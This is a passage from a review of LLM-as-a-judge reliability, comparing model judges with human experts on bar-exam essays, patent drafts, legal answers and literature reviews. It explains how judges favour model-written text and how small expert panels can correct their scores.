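The two model judges agreed with each other about 75% of the time, even on criteria where they often disagreed with the experts. Two judges that always chose the longer draft would agree every time, even when the shorter one was better. Zhao and colleagues suspect that both models favour fluent, well-formatted text and give too little weight to whether the citations support the claims. Models also learn from much of the same text, so a second model is a much weaker check than a second expert with different training.

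Models can agree closely by taking the same side of a dispute, as a study of Thai bar-exam essays shows. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and three models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) marked the same 15 answers from 0 to 10. All six had the question, the official marking rules, a reference answer and the candidate's answer. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.77 among the models and 0.36 among the examiners.

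The whole difference comes from one of the three questions. On the ten answers to the other two, alpha was 0.75 for both groups. On the disputed question, three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides it. The rules give 0 or 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but do not specify a mark for this omission. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2, and the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8.

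The three models gave these answers between 5.5 and 7. Akarajaradwong and colleagues then extended the panel to 26 models, and 22 of them came close to the two lenient examiners. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, which averaged 2.3, came close to the strict one, and its marks were not consistently in that examiner's range. The models' higher alpha therefore shows that they share one reading of a rule that allows two, not that they know Thai law better than the examiners.

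The strict reading could also disappear when researchers choose a judge, because picking the model that best matches the panel's average tends to rule out any model that agrees with the minority. The alphas are uncertain because there are only 15 answers, and the 95% interval for the examiners runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

### Reliability on each criterion

*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, September 2026) compared a model judge with a patent attorney on 22 patent drafts. Both scored each draft from 1 to 10 on five criteria. The model scored each draft five times, and the team averaged the results.

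| Criterion | Correlation with the attorney | Judge's score minus the attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience to a patent examiner's objections | 0.042 | +1.58 |
| Claim strength | 0.103 | +0.06 |
| Strength of the technical disclosure | 0.624 | +3.41 |
| Figure quality | 0.825 | +2.61 |
| Readiness for filing | 0.207 | +1.57 |
| Overall | 0.717 | +1.85 |

The judge's overall correlation of 0.717 makes it look fairly dependable, but its correlations are near zero on criteria of great legal importance, and good figures don't make up for weak claims.

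The correlation of 0.103 on claim strength leaves open whether the judge can tell strong claims from weak ones. Its scores differed from the attorney's by only 0.32 points on average, so the two probably gave similar scores to nearly every draft. As with the teachers' grammar marks for GPT-2's stories, a low figure proves little when the scores hardly vary. The 95% interval for the correlation is also wide, from about −0.33 to 0.50. Drafts that varied more in quality would be a better test, and a second attorney would show how closely two attorneys agree.

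On figure quality, by contrast, the judge ranked the drafts much as the attorney did but scored them 2.61 points higher. Such a judge can help pick the better of two drafts, but not decide whether a draft is good enough to file.

The judge also scored most of the AI drafts higher than those of a skilled human drafter, especially on disclosure and figures, the two criteria on which it was most lenient compared with the attorney. If it was more lenient towards AI drafts than human ones, that could explain some or all of the AI drafts' lead.

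Using the judge to improve drafts makes its errors more serious. A fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol raised its average score from 5.43 to 6.71 over four rounds of revision with the judge's comments, and to 6.33 with only a request to improve the draft. Koike-Akino and colleagues warn that higher scores from the judge do not establish that an attorney would see the same improvement.

Model judges tend to agree more closely with experts on specific criteria. In *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers to questions about online safety. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on whether answers contained particular facts, and at 0.78 on delivery, such as tone. The team revised the judge's instructions until the correlation stopped improving, so both correlations may be somewhat lower on new answers.

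Agreement between judges and experts also varies widely within a single field. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports correlations from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. The lower figures mostly come from open-ended counselling and clinical texts that raters scored on several qualities. Judges have also improved since 2024, when *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues) found that GPT-4 chose the same answer as dietitians 68% of the time and as psychologists 64% of the time.

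### Judges that come closer to the experts

Three teams got better results by giving the judge something from experts to work with, though each used it differently.

OpenAI trained a grader based on GPT-5 to compare *GDPval* documents as the professionals had. It agreed with them 65.7% of the time, and they agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Assuming chance agreement of 50%, the grader's margin over chance was about three quarters of the professionals'. It agreed with the professionals less often on documents by OpenAI's own strong models, so it may have favoured text like its own. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that needed internet access or software the grader could not run. They still recommend grading by experts.

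*Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) presents DeCE, a method that evaluates answers to legal questions against answers written by legal editors at Thomson Reuters. For each question, a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turns the editors' required information into a checklist and looks for each item in the answer being tested. It also splits that answer into separate claims and checks them against the editors' answer.

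In one example, a question about malpractice suits in Minnesota, the tested answer met 3 of 4 required items, giving it a coverage of 0.75. The editors' answer supported 4 of the tested answer's 6 claims, giving it a precision of 0.67. Yu and colleagues combine the two in a score called F2, which gives more weight to coverage.

F2 = 5 × precision × coverage ÷ (4 × precision + coverage)

The Minnesota answer scores 0.73. Coverage gets more weight because a legal question often has several valid citations, and the method counts a correct citation as unsupported if the editors did not include it.

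Four legal experts scored five models' answers to 20 questions, 100 answers in all. The correlation between the experts' F2 scores and DeCE's was 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a judge that gave each answer a single mark and 0.12 for the word-overlap score BLEU. The comparison with the single-mark judge may be uneven, because experts gave single marks only to GPT-4o's answers, which probably vary less in quality than answers by five models.

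Experts contributed to DeCE mainly through the answers the editors wrote. Experts who reviewed the model's 979 checklist items revised only 11.95% of them. But only one expert scored each answer, so there is no agreement between experts to compare with the 0.78. The study used the editors' answers only as reference texts, so it cannot show whether DeCE would score a lawyer's answer fairly.

After Qwen's failure, Zhao and colleagues built LitJudge, a judge that works from examples. For each new comparison, they show the model up to three earlier comparisons of drafts with a similar structure and up to three on similar topics, all with the experts' verdicts. They also show it up to three research gaps taken from human drafts. The table gives the rank correlation between the judge's and the experts' rankings of the writers on overall utility.

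| Model used as judge | Without examples | As LitJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.467 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.636 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.770 | 0.952 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.809 | 0.976 |

Choosing relevant examples matters, since Qwen reached only 0.634 with the same number of random ones. Stronger models also did better without help, so part of the original failure came from the choice of judge. GPT-5.4 must have ranked the human drafts third or higher, because a correlation of 0.952 across ten writers would otherwise be impossible.

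Some of the improvement may come from the judge learning to recognise the human drafts. The research gaps it is given come only from drafts by people, so it could learn to reward suggestions that resemble theirs. Zhao and colleagues raise a related concern, that a judge trained on experts' preferences may penalise unconventional reviews. However, they found that LitJudge also outperformed the plain judge in held-out AI subfields and in a small biology study.

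### What the human baseline adds

Suppose the fictional hospital asks its physicians and a model judge to score letters by a colleague and two models, with these average marks.

| Writer | Physicians' mark | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Model A | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Model B | 3.8 | 4.5 |

The judge adds 0.7 to both models' marks, so it puts A ahead of B by 0.3 points, as the physicians do. A test on the two models alone would show no error in its ranking. With the colleague's letters included, the hospital can see that the judge has changed the gap for model A from +0.4 to −0.4.

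This happened in LitReview Arena, where Qwen's ranking of the nine systems on overall utility, without the human drafts, differs from the experts' by only two swaps of adjacent systems (rank correlation 0.97). Adding the human drafts lowers the correlation to 0.64. Zhao and colleagues report 0.467, perhaps because they calculated it from the 500 sampled comparisons alone. A developer could have relied on Qwen to choose between Sonar and Claude, but it would have misled anyone deciding whether to replace a human reviewer.

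Other studies have found the same bias in fiction and summaries. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge that did not know who had written each story gave every model-written story a perfect score on several criteria, including originality. Human raters did not share the judge's preference for these stories. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that judges prefer model-written summaries to human ones, even when a different, smaller model wrote them. The preference was stronger when the two summaries shared fewer words.

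Formatting may be part of the reason. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five model judges with two human readers on 30 pairs of answers. Four of the judges chose the answer with formatting such as headings and lists more often than the readers did. One of the readers was an author of the study, so this is weak evidence.

The German law study is an exception. Its judge's marks were about right on average for human solutions and about half a point out of 100 too low for model solutions. That judge had a reference solution and a detailed rubric, while Qwen had only five short questions. The models and tasks also differed, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

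Overall agreement can't reveal this kind of bias because it doesn't show which side the judge's errors favour. Suppose experts prefer the model's document in 48 of 100 comparisons, with no ties, and a judge disagrees with them on 34. If half of the disagreements favour each side, the judge's win rate for the model is still 48%. If all 34 favour the model, it is 82%. Agreement is 66% in both cases, so researchers should report the judge's errors separately for human and model texts.

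A hospital can then use a small panel to correct the judge. Suppose the judge gives 400 letters by a new model an average of 4.7, and physicians read a random 40 of them. If the physicians give those 40 an average of 3.9 and the judge gives them 4.6, the judge's scores are 0.7 too high on average, and the best estimate for all 400 letters is 4.0. The judge's scores for the human letters have to be corrected separately, and the physicians have to read a new sample whenever the model changes.
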